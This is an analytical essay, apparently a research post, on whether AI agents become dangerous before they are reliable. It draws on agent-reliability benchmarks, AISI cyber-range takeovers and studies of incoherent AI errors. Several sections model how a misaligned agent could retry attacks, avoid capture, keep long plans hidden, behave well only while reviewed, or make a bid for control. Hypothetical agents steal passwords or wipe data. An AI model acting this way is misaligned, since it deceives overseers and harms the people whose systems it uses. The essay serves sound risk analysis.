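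One commenter objected that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, since the next decision can correct most mistakes. Another remembered reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. Others attributed some of this human reliability to the engineers who design roads and cars, to long improvement in surgical methods, and to institutions that catch people's errors. One argued that people are reliable at these tasks because a task that people could not do reliably would not exist, or would exist in a more forgiving form.

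These objections undermine the number of nines, which depends mostly on how many decisions one counts in a mile. They don't change the death rate per mile, which is the figure a regulator would use. Another commenter pointed out that it makes no difference to an employer whether people are reliable on their own or because of their training and procedures. An AI system that cannot use the same procedures is still the less reliable choice. The thread also gives the best reason to expect this problem. Jobs have evolved around the mistakes people make, so a form that catches swapped digits, for example, will not catch a supplier that an AI system made up.

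The human record can be a stricter standard than *r*/*L*. Suppose a robotaxi firm pays $1 a mile for a safety driver who would prevent every fatal crash, and counts a death as a $10 million loss. By the formula, it should remove the safety driver once its cars would kill fewer than one person per ten million miles without one. That is ten times the death rate of ordinary American driving, and a regulator would be very unlikely to allow it. For dangerous work, the threshold depends on what the public will accept as well as on the firm's costs.

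Firms sometimes meet a strict standard by taking the risky part of the job away from the AI. To match the staff, a language model serving McDonald's customers could insult no more than one in 2.5 billion of them, by alyssavance's estimate. When alyssavance worked on AI for the company's drive-throughs, the developers did not let the language model write any text, and people approved every line of dialogue in advance.

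### What the Princeton tests measured

The revised version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The Princeton team ran them on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code and read files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline. It talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

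The team ran every task five times and, where the developer allowed it, switched off the usual source of randomness in a model's answers. It also reworded each instruction five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as data field names and time formats. After each task it asked the agent how confident it was, and it used another language model to check for broken rules.

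The results feed twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** has four: whether repeated runs produce the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** has three: how much accuracy survives rewording, broken tools and a changed environment.
- **Predictability** has three. Calibration is whether an agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, discrimination is whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right, and the Brier score combines the two.
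- **Safety** has two: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are. The team leaves these out of its overall score, because an average would hide rare disasters.

The modest gains in reliability were uneven. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* found moderate gains on τ-bench over 24 months and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Accuracy rose steadily on both. Recent models did improve on some of the twelve metrics. They are noticeably better calibrated and break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. Most agents also cope well with broken tools, but several still fail when somebody rewords the same request. Larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. The team suggests that they vary more between runs because they have more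 ways to do a task.

Poor discrimination is probably the most expensive of these weaknesses for an employer. Suppose an agent gets 5% of a firm's invoices wrong but is unsure about nearly all the ones it gets wrong. The firm could accept the invoices the agent is confident about and pay somebody to check the rest. It might then have three nines on most of its invoices, even though the agent's average hadn't improved. The discrimination score is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On Princeton University's tracker, the 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeds 80% of the time, is one of the two that score 0.54. For now, a firm has to test an agent to find out which invoices it can handle, because the agent's own confidence is a poor guide.

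A count of nines measures how often an agent fails, so accuracy is the figure to compare with the commercial threshold, not the reliability scores. The team designed its reliability metrics not to rise automatically with accuracy, because it considers reliability to be about how an agent fails. An agent that fails at everything is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17% of the time, yet its outcomes are more consistent than those of ten others. The highest accuracy on the tracker is below 90%, or one nine. This is good evidence that agents released by May 2026 could not do work of this kind unattended if errors were costly. It is weaker evidence that agents gain nines slowly, because accuracy, unlike reliability, rose quickly.

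### One success in five, or five in a row

Two measures show why consistency matters so much. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different scores. Here are two that both succeed 80% of the time on average, with the Princeton team's score for outcome consistency, which is (2*p* − 1)² averaged over tasks:

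| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |

An employer who wants unattended work should prefer the first agent and hand over only the tasks it always gets right, because no task is safe to give the second. The Princeton team found a substantial gap between pass@k (succeeding at least once in k tries) and pass^k (succeeding in all k tries) in every agent tested, which suggests that these agents resemble the second more than an employer would like.

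A high pass^k also becomes harder to achieve as the number of tasks grows. To have a 90% chance of getting 1,000 invoices right in a row, an agent needs to get each one right 99.99% of the time, which is four nines.

The second agent is better for anyone who can tolerate failed attempts and recognise a success. People usually make this point about intruders, but it also applies to a good deal of honest work. A programmer, for example, can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes the tests. The whole argument therefore rests on the difference between work where failures are tolerable and successes are easy to recognise, and work where they are not. Commercial work and harmful work each include both kinds.

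The Princeton figures have limits. The 26 τ-bench tasks amount to 130 runs per agent, and an agent that succeeded in every run might still fail 2% of the time, so the test could not confirm even two nines. The team connected each model to its tools in only one way per benchmark, and a different arrangement might change the results. The team acknowledges that its choice of metrics is partly subjective, and it relied on a language model to judge safety. In the first version of the work, the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task with both successes and failures, and some agents were able to find GAIA's answers in a file or online. The team fixed both problems in the revised figures, and the main finding held.

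### Agents at work before they are reliable

Businesses have started using agents without waiting for many nines of reliability, most clearly in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. The company came close to the target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

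Reviewers could not keep up with about twice as many pull requests each, and within months automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, as did fixes after merging.

The formula helps explain this. When reviewers become the bottleneck, an hour of their time costs the firm more because other work waits for it. This higher *r* lowers the threshold, so a firm can have good reason to drop review even if its agent is no more reliable than before. Software also has a low *L*, since developers can usually undo a bad change. On this reading, the company moved most of the way to unattended work without anyone deciding that the agents were reliable enough.

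The flat rate of undone changes is only partly reassuring. At twice the volume, the same rate means about twice as many bad changes, and it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. He and colleagues also describe the company as an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limits on how much its developers could use the tools, so other firms may not see the same results.

Open projects show a similar pattern. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 paper on AI-written pull requests, summarises several earlier studies of public code. One found that many of these requests get no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing of the rest. Another covered 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on code written by people. This gives some reason to think that *r* is higher for an agent's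 work.

People still have to approve most finished software before it is released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They estimated that three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone) together raised the number of commits, which are small saved changes to code, by 180%. Pull requests rose about two and a half times, close to what He and colleagues saw. But releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%.

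Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need human effort, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this effort, so even unlimited automatic coding would produce only a limited gain in finished software. If they are right, a firm that could safely drop review would gain a great deal, and the pressure to drop it will grow as agents write more. A lack of customers might also be keeping releases down, since new apps became more common in four large app marketplaces but their total use did not rise.

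Outside programming, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. In a May 2026 survey reported by TechTarget, the analyst Bob Laliberte asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in decisions about their networks. Sixty percent had the AI recommend a step that a person then triggered, while 28.5% let it act autonomously. The autonomous share was about 20% in Laliberte's earlier surveys, but those seem to have offered fewer answer choices, so the rise is uncertain. Asked for the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% chose trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and become comfortable with it.

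They have some reason to hesitate. The same article describes tests by Microsoft Research in which agents working through 20 steps on a document corrupted it 25% of the time on average. An agent that gets each step right 98.6% of the time would fail about as often over 20 steps. Even so, more than a quarter of those surveyed said they already let AI act by itself. We can't tell from the survey whether they chose actions that are easy to undo or are taking risks they have not worked out.

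Step 1 of the argument is therefore false as a claim about deployment. Firms deploy agents that fail often, because a person checks the work or because failures do little harm. As a claim about unattended work, it is true only when an uncaught error costs far more than a review. There is also no single date when firms begin to trust agents, since they drop review task by task. Some will drop it too early, because they see the cost of reviewers every month but the cost of a rare error only when it happens.

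### From deployed to trusted

An agent can work unattended even when nobody has good grounds to trust it. If a reviewer approves every change without reading it, the agent's output takes effect unchecked, regardless of the firm's policy. Trust, in the sense that matters for step 1, requires evidence of reliability as well as unattended work.

According to Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), that evidence must include a definition of failure, a description of the conditions under which the claim of reliability holds, and measured results for the system the firm will use. The results stop being good evidence when the model, its tools or its data change. Pan, Hong and Xie also observe that people who report AI failures rarely record how many tasks the systems performed, so readers cannot calculate failure rates from the reports.

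This kind of evidence takes a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has three nines, a firm needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. For five nines it needs about 300,000. At 1,000 invoices a month, testing for three nines takes three months and testing for five takes 25 years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, so a firm that began the three-month test on the day Opus 4.6 came out would not have finished before Opus 4.7 replaced it. The firm could keep the old model, or pool its records with other firms. Otherwise, firms will trust agents later than their reliability justifies, and the commercial threshold will seem further away than it is.

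Even a long record of success is weak evidence of an agent's aims. In a comment on alyssavance's post, the essayist Gwern objected that accident statistics leave out pilots who crash on purpose. The reply was that deliberate killing is analogous to misalignment rather than error, and is very rare. Wikipedia lists eight such crashes on commercial flights in fifty years, some of them doubtful, among roughly a billion flights. Such a pilot may fly perfectly well, so a test of flying skill would not reveal his intent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* likewise warns that an AI agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

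A better definition of failure helps a little. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions and unsafe tool use as failures even when the result is correct, so an agent that steals a password to finish an invoice on time has failed. But the firm can count only the violations it detects. It also collects its evidence while somebody is checking the work, which is no longer true once it drops review. This matters little if the agent is merely careless, since its slips don't depend on who is watching. But a misaligned agent might process 3,000 invoices correctly under review and behave differently once the reviewer has gone.

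## How much reliability a harmful agent needs

### Why retries lower the threshold

Unattended office work needs a high chance that all *k* attempts succeed (pass^k), but many harms need only a high chance that at least one does (pass@k). If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.3, that is 83% for five attempts and 97% for ten.

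Suppose a serious chance of doing the harm means a 50% chance. An agent with one attempt then needs a 50% success rate. With ten attempts it needs 6.7% per attempt, and with 100 it needs 0.7%, so ten times as many attempts cut the required success rate about tenfold. For the firm with 1,000 invoices, higher volume instead raised the required reliability, and it needed four nines for a good chance of getting them all right.

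An attacker who wants money can calculate a threshold much as a firm does. If an attempt costs *c* and a success brings in *G*, attempts pay on average when

*p* > *c*/*G*

Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, gives some idea of *c*. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long simulated attack at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If a success were worth $10,000, attempts at that price would be profitable on average at any success rate above 0.85%. The real threshold is higher, because the $85 covers only computing and leaves out the cost of getting into the network, the cost of turning stolen data into money, and the risk of prison.

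Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) base a general warning on this kind of reasoning in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They consider criminals who want the largest total profit from many victims and don't care who the victims are. They argue that failed attempts hardly hold such criminals back as long as each attempt is cheap. Until now, the shortage of skilled people has protected small and obscure systems, because the expert labour needed to break into each one cost more than the break-in would earn.

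Zhuo and colleagues argue from costs and did not measure anyone's profits. They list the best agents' results on four benchmarks for generating attacks, which range from 0.2% to 54.5%. All four rates are far too low for running payroll unattended. At the prices above, three would be high enough to make theft profitable, although a benchmark task is only one part of a real attack.

### Failures that repeat

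The formula stops working when failures are correlated. Suppose 30% of companies have a weakness that the agent can always exploit, and it can never break into the other 70%. Its average success rate is still 30%, but ten attempts on one company give the same 30% chance of success as one. If it tries ten different companies instead, its chance of getting into at least one is again 97%.

| How the 30% average comes about | Ten attempts on one target | One attempt on each of ten targets |
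|---|---|---|
| Every target falls 30% of the time | 97% | 97% |
| Half the targets fall 60% of the time, half never | 50% | 97% |
| 30% of targets always fall, 70% never | 30% | 97% |

An attacker who wants one particular company's secrets needs to know which row is true, while one who will take any victim doesn't. The attacker with a particular target will find out quickly. In the middle row, three consecutive failures reduce the chance that the target is in the vulnerable half from 50% to 6%.

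Changing targets helps only if the agent failed because of something about the target. An agent that lacks a skill needed for every attack will fail at every company it tries. Successes can also share a cause. If thousands of companies run the same faulty program, an agent that learns to exploit the fault can use it on all of them. This makes the break-ins more likely to come all at once, but doesn't change their expected number.

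### Retrying one stage

An agent is much more likely to finish a long plan if it can retry a failed stage than if any mistake means starting again. If a plan has nine stages and the agent completes each one 70% of the time, it gets through all nine in a single run 4% of the time. But if completed stages stay completed, as when a stolen password keeps working, the agent can retry just the stage that failed. Allowing up to three tries at each stage raises its chance of finishing to 78%. If it keeps going until it succeeds, it needs about 13 attempts at individual stages on average, compared with 79 if every failure sends it back to the start.

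This weakens the earlier objection about length. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent that processes 99% of ten-minute invoices correctly has a one-in-ten chance of completing a harmful task that takes a skilled person 38 hours. For a 100-hour task, its chance is 0.24%. But if that task divides into ten equal stages and the agent can try each one up to three times, its chance rises to 38%. Success then depends more on the length of the longest stage than on the length of the whole plan.

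Honest work also has checkpoints, such as the tests that show a programmer whether code works. In both honest and harmful work, the agent must be able to tell when it has finished a stage, and a failed attempt must leave the earlier stages intact. An attacker can find out whether a stolen password works by trying it, but entering an invoice doesn't show a bookkeeper whether it was coded correctly. However, a defender who notices the theft can change the passwords, while nobody at the firm is trying to undo the bookkeeper's progress.

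### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI has built several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, ending in a full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, a structure in which an agent can retry one stage.

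Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The model completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. A model that completed each step 96% of the time, and stopped at the first step it could not complete, would finish about as often. That is well below two nines per step, even though each run was long enough for the model to retry when something did not work.

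In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60% with much confidence. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by July, two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed The Last Ones on average.

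Neither range had active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after being given access to them.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts AISI published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

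Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, and an important Windows security feature was off. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It added that, given the security practices it commonly sees, the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks by themselves.

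AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That may be true of the models' skill, but the lack of defenders and the head start both made the attack easier.

Twelve successes in twelve trials don't establish even one nine of reliability (90%), since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in 20. An employer would want thousands more trials before trusting the agent with work, but a thief wouldn't need them.

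Zero Energy also illustrates correlated failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so running it again would probably have achieved little. Both newer models succeeded every time. If success on a hardened target tends to go from never to always between one model and the next, retries bring the danger forward by no more than the interval between those models. On The Last Ones, by contrast, Mythos Preview had a success rate of 3 in 10, so an attacker with ten independent attempts would almost certainly have got through.

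Harmful tasks may be no harder for agents, hour for hour, than commercial ones. In AISI's set of short, self-contained cyber tasks, which is separate from the ranges, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that AISI estimates take an expert eight hours or more. The best agent in the Princeton tests succeeded on fewer than nine in ten web-research and customer-service tasks, most of which a person could do much faster. Six tasks are very few, and none involved an opponent, but the results suggest that hacking is among the things agents do most reliably, perhaps because it resembles programming and usually provides a clear sign of success.

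### Which harms allow retries

Opportunistic attacks on many targets fit step 3 of the argument best. The attacker can choose among thousands of companies, move on after a failure and stop after a success. A success rate of 1% might be enough, and if the NCSC is right, some existing models exceed that against ordinary networks. The harm is usually the ordinary kind, but it could be much worse if the targets included hospitals or water companies, or if one shared fault gave attackers access to thousands of networks at once. The argument also applies more clearly to criminals than to misaligned agents, because a criminal can take money from anyone, while an agent that steals a password to finish its task needs that particular password.

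Theft from one defended target allows fewer retries. The thief can't avoid correlated failures by switching targets, and each failed attempt may warn the defenders. Checkpoints still help, since a thief who has reached the inner network doesn't have to start again from outside. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, found that the model had a 100% average success rate on short challenges in simulated network attack. It scored only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and had no success against fully hardened targets. The Zero Energy result does not contradict this, because AISI's network had no defenders to evade. An agent probably needs to succeed on most attempts against one well-defended company, and progress seems slower on the tasks this requires. Step 3 is plausible here only if the defence is poor or the thief is patient.

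Destructive accidents require no minimum success rate, because nobody is trying to cause them. The retry formula still applies, with the chance of disaster in place of the chance of success. If an agent wipes out something irreplaceable once in 100,000 tasks, and firms give it a million tasks, they should expect about ten disasters, even if no firm is especially careless. Such accidents are the clearest case of danger before reliability, since an agent can cause them without even one nine of reliability.

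But accidents give little support to the claim about misaligned agents. Most are blunders, and firms can limit them by restricting what an agent may delete or spend. When a misaligned agent causes an accident by using forbidden means, greater skill may make the accident worse, because a more skilled agent can get past more obstacles.

An irreversible bid for control is the hardest case for step 3. It may allow only one attempt, because people who survive a failed bid will shut down the system responsible and examine similar systems. Preparations can still have checkpoints, so an agent might retry them many times. But the bid itself has to work, and so does everything afterwards. Suppose the agent keeps people from regaining control with 99.9% reliability each day, and a single lapse ends its control. It then has a 69% chance of staying in control for a year and a 16% chance of staying in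 control for five. Redundant systems might survive a lapse, as companies do, but people or AI systems would have to build them.

Even so, attempts to take control that are unlikely to succeed are not safe to ignore. A 10% chance that people permanently lose control would be a terrible risk, even if an agent that wants to survive would wait for better odds. Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI, which attacks only when it is nearly certain that it can hide everything, is careful and has time to wait. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next month might gamble, as might one that misjudges its chances. If 100 such agents each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The assumption of independence is weak, however, because the first few failures would probably change what people allow the remaining agents to do.

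### Whether an unreliable agent can hold an aim

The calculations so far assume that the agent keeps pursuing the same goal. But an agent that loses track of a customer's request halfway through might also lose track of a harmful plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea, asking whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in scattered ways that serve no goal.

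They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias and no variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

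The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into two halves by length of reasoning, the longer half was more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

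Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

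Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, step 5 is weaker than it looks, and AI agents are less likely to carry out long plans against people than to blunder.

RobertM objected in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that the ratio of variance to total error is a poor measure of danger. By this definition, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, while a rock is perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that the paper almost entirely rules out deliberately deceptive models by assumption. This is a serious gap because a model that hid its aims during tests would give the right answers and show little bias.

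Sohl-Dickstein, the last author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that we would be in a much better position if we had a model with so little bias. He expects simple definitions and measured trends to predict the errors of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do. In the comments on RobertM's post, a commenter writing as one of the authors agreed that parts of the paper overstated what the results imply for alignment, and wanted to revise especially the accompanying blog post.

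A second critic, in *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, argued that the main experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion about longer reasoning. The experiment sorts questions by how long models reason about them, and models tend to reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain the result. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and the comparison within each question partly addresses it. But that comparison doesn't show that length causes incoherence, because a model that has become confused may reason for longer as a result.

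RobertM is right about the ratio. Anyone worried about a hostile agent needs to know how likely it is to stay on course for long enough to do harm, and error-incoherence does not measure that. The tests also measured departures from the task researchers had set, and did not check whether an agent with a harmful aim would forget that aim.

The measure does show that retrying can often fix incoherent failures, which Hägele and colleagues mention only briefly. On a task with one pass-or-fail test, an agent that passes with probability *p* has an average squared error of 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. In the table of targets above, error-incoherence (variance as a share of error) is 0.3 in the first row, where ten attempts on one target give a 97% chance of success. It is 0.17 in the middle row, where the chance is 50%, and 0 in the last, where it is 30%. So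 if an agent's failures at burglary are mostly incoherent, they matter less to a burglar who can retry. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't undo a real-world action to try again. An agent can get around this for some harms by moving to another target or returning to a checkpoint, but it can't for a bid for control.

*The Hot Mess of AI* used models from 2025, so AISI's later tests are better evidence of how coherently agents pursue a goal that someone gives them. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4, and every completed run succeeded. Those models formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools while still pursuing the objective. Incoherence therefore offers little protection against a criminal who gives a capable agent a clear instruction.

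Unreliability may offer more protection against an agent with an aim of its own. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. An agent whose aim appears in only some runs could still cause harm that takes a single run, but it would have more trouble carrying out a plan that takes months. If each new session had a 90% chance of continuing the plan, the plan would survive ten sessions only 35% of the time. The odds would be higher if the agent left itself notes or if the aim came from something all its sessions share.

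Training is one such source. Hägele and colleagues separate bias caused by a model missing its training objective from bias caused by developers specifying the wrong objective. They believe their own tasks involved little of the second kind. They worry that it would come to dominate where developers do specify the wrong objective, because the other errors shrink as models become more capable. Such a mistake would affect every copy of the model, and running the model again would not remove it.

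## Limited access and the risk of being caught

The two strongest objections to the argument concern access and the risk of being caught. An agent with the skill to do harm, and an aim that lasts from one session to the next, still needs access to things like payment systems, hospital records or water pumps, and their owners decide who gets in. This objection applies to step 5, which assumes that misaligned agents have the access they need. An agent that does get in may be caught on its first clumsy attempt. This objection applies to step 3, because low success rates are tolerable only if failures have little consequence for the agent.

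### Would anyone give an unreliable agent access?

A commenter on *Why I take short timelines seriously* compared an AI software engineer to a self-driving car. Not crashing is part of driving skill, the commenter argued, so a car that drives well 99% of the time and crashes fatally the other 1% shouldn't be called skilled but unreliable. An AI engineer with a 1% rate of bizarre failures would be stressful to supervise, and somebody would have to limit the damage it could do. The commenter concluded that people will not give AI systems much control until they are reliable, and that the systems will not transform anything before then.

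Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about institutions in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a system must perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. In their example, if a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access that the job requires.

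Their evidence is mostly about the slow spread of AI where errors have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. They also found that the safer self-driving companies did better commercially.

If they are right, agents would become reliable enough for commercial work before they became dangerous. A theft needs only a 10% success rate, but no agent could get access to the money until it was 99.9% reliable.

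One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is evidence against this, though. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The hospitals were using the tool before anyone had shown that it worked there. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that when a person must approve every action, the person often starts approving without checking, or the firm loses to a less careful rival. The first of these happened to some extent at the software company that could not keep up with its AI-written pull requests.

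More fundamentally, reviewing an agent's output does not limit its access, and the harm it can do depends on that access. A programming agent may run commands on a company computer for hours even if a person reviews every code change it makes. Firms can therefore give access to an agent they distrust, and often they have to, because they cannot learn how it handles their real invoices without letting it handle some. Much of the testing can use copied records and a fake payment system, but this gives weaker evidence than testing on the real systems. Developers also have good reason to use a new model in their own research before they sell it.

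An agent can also take access that nobody gave it. The models that completed AISI's simulated attacks started with a foothold in a network and took over the rest. The reply about a system that can "employ itself" depends at least partly on agents taking access like this. But a break-in can fail, and somebody may notice it, so an agent that overcomes limited access this way risks being caught.

Limiting an agent's access does little to stop criminals, who can supply a computer, a target and a stolen password themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they discuss phishing. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they want the main defences to be elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers.

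A series of increasingly important jobs also might not expose an agent that behaves well in order to gain access. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals. Even if they are too optimistic, this kind of deception does not support the claim that danger comes first, because an agent that did years of excellent work before misusing its position would have been reliable enough for commerce before it did any harm.

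The access objection is therefore strong for powers that institutions hand over slowly, such as control of a power grid or authority over large payments, but weak for a command line, a mailbox and an internet connection. An agent needs these tools to do office work under supervision, and they may be enough to cause the ordinary harms that fit step 3 best.

### When one failure can end the attempts

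In the earlier calculations, a failed attempt cost only time and money. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, ends in capture with probability *d*, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. Capture means that people stop the agent for good. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or people capture it, then

chance of eventual success = *p*/(*p* + *d*)

Attempts that end in neither success nor capture drop out of the formula, because they only delay the result.

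| Success per attempt | Capture per attempt | Eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The agent's chance of eventual success depends only on the ratio of *p* to *d*. To have at least an even chance, it must be at least as likely to succeed on each attempt as to be caught. That could be very hard against a careful bank and easy against a company that never reads its security logs. If every failure leads to capture, *d* is 1 − *p* and the formula gives *p*, because the agent has only one attempt.

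The risk of being caught also reduces the advantage of having many copies. Suppose the 100 agents in the earlier example, each with a 1% chance of success, act one after another, and each attempt has a 10% chance of alerting people who then stop all the rest. The chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63% to 9%, and adding another thousand agents would hardly raise it. If all 100 acted before anyone could respond, the chance would return to 63%, but they would have to coordinate.

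A developer can shut down every copy of a misaligned model that it controls, but a criminal who loses an account can open another, and one who runs a model on his own computers doesn't need an account. The formula still applies to criminals, but *d* becomes the chance that the police catch the person, which may be tiny for someone working from abroad.

Long secret plans require much more reliability. If a plan has 1,000 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, the plan stays hidden 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of staying hidden, the risk at each step must be about 0.01%, so the agent needs four nines, as many as the firm with 1,000 invoices needed. For plans like this, step 3 looks false, because causing the harm takes as much reliability as doing the commercial work.

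But an agent can make a mistake without being exposed. A wrong invoice is a failure even if nobody notices it, whereas a botched step in a secret plan does no damage to the plan if it looks like an ordinary bug. The risks at different steps may also be correlated. If nine plans in ten leave no trace that anyone monitors, and the tenth has a 1% chance of exposure at each step, the average risk per step is still 0.1%, yet 90% of the plans stay hidden. Short plans can also tolerate a far higher risk per step. Even with a 1% risk at every step, a 32-step attack, the length of AISI's The Last Ones, would stay hidden 72% of the time. An agent would therefore need many nines mainly for long campaigns, which include most of the ways it might prepare a bid for control.

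### How much an agent has to lose

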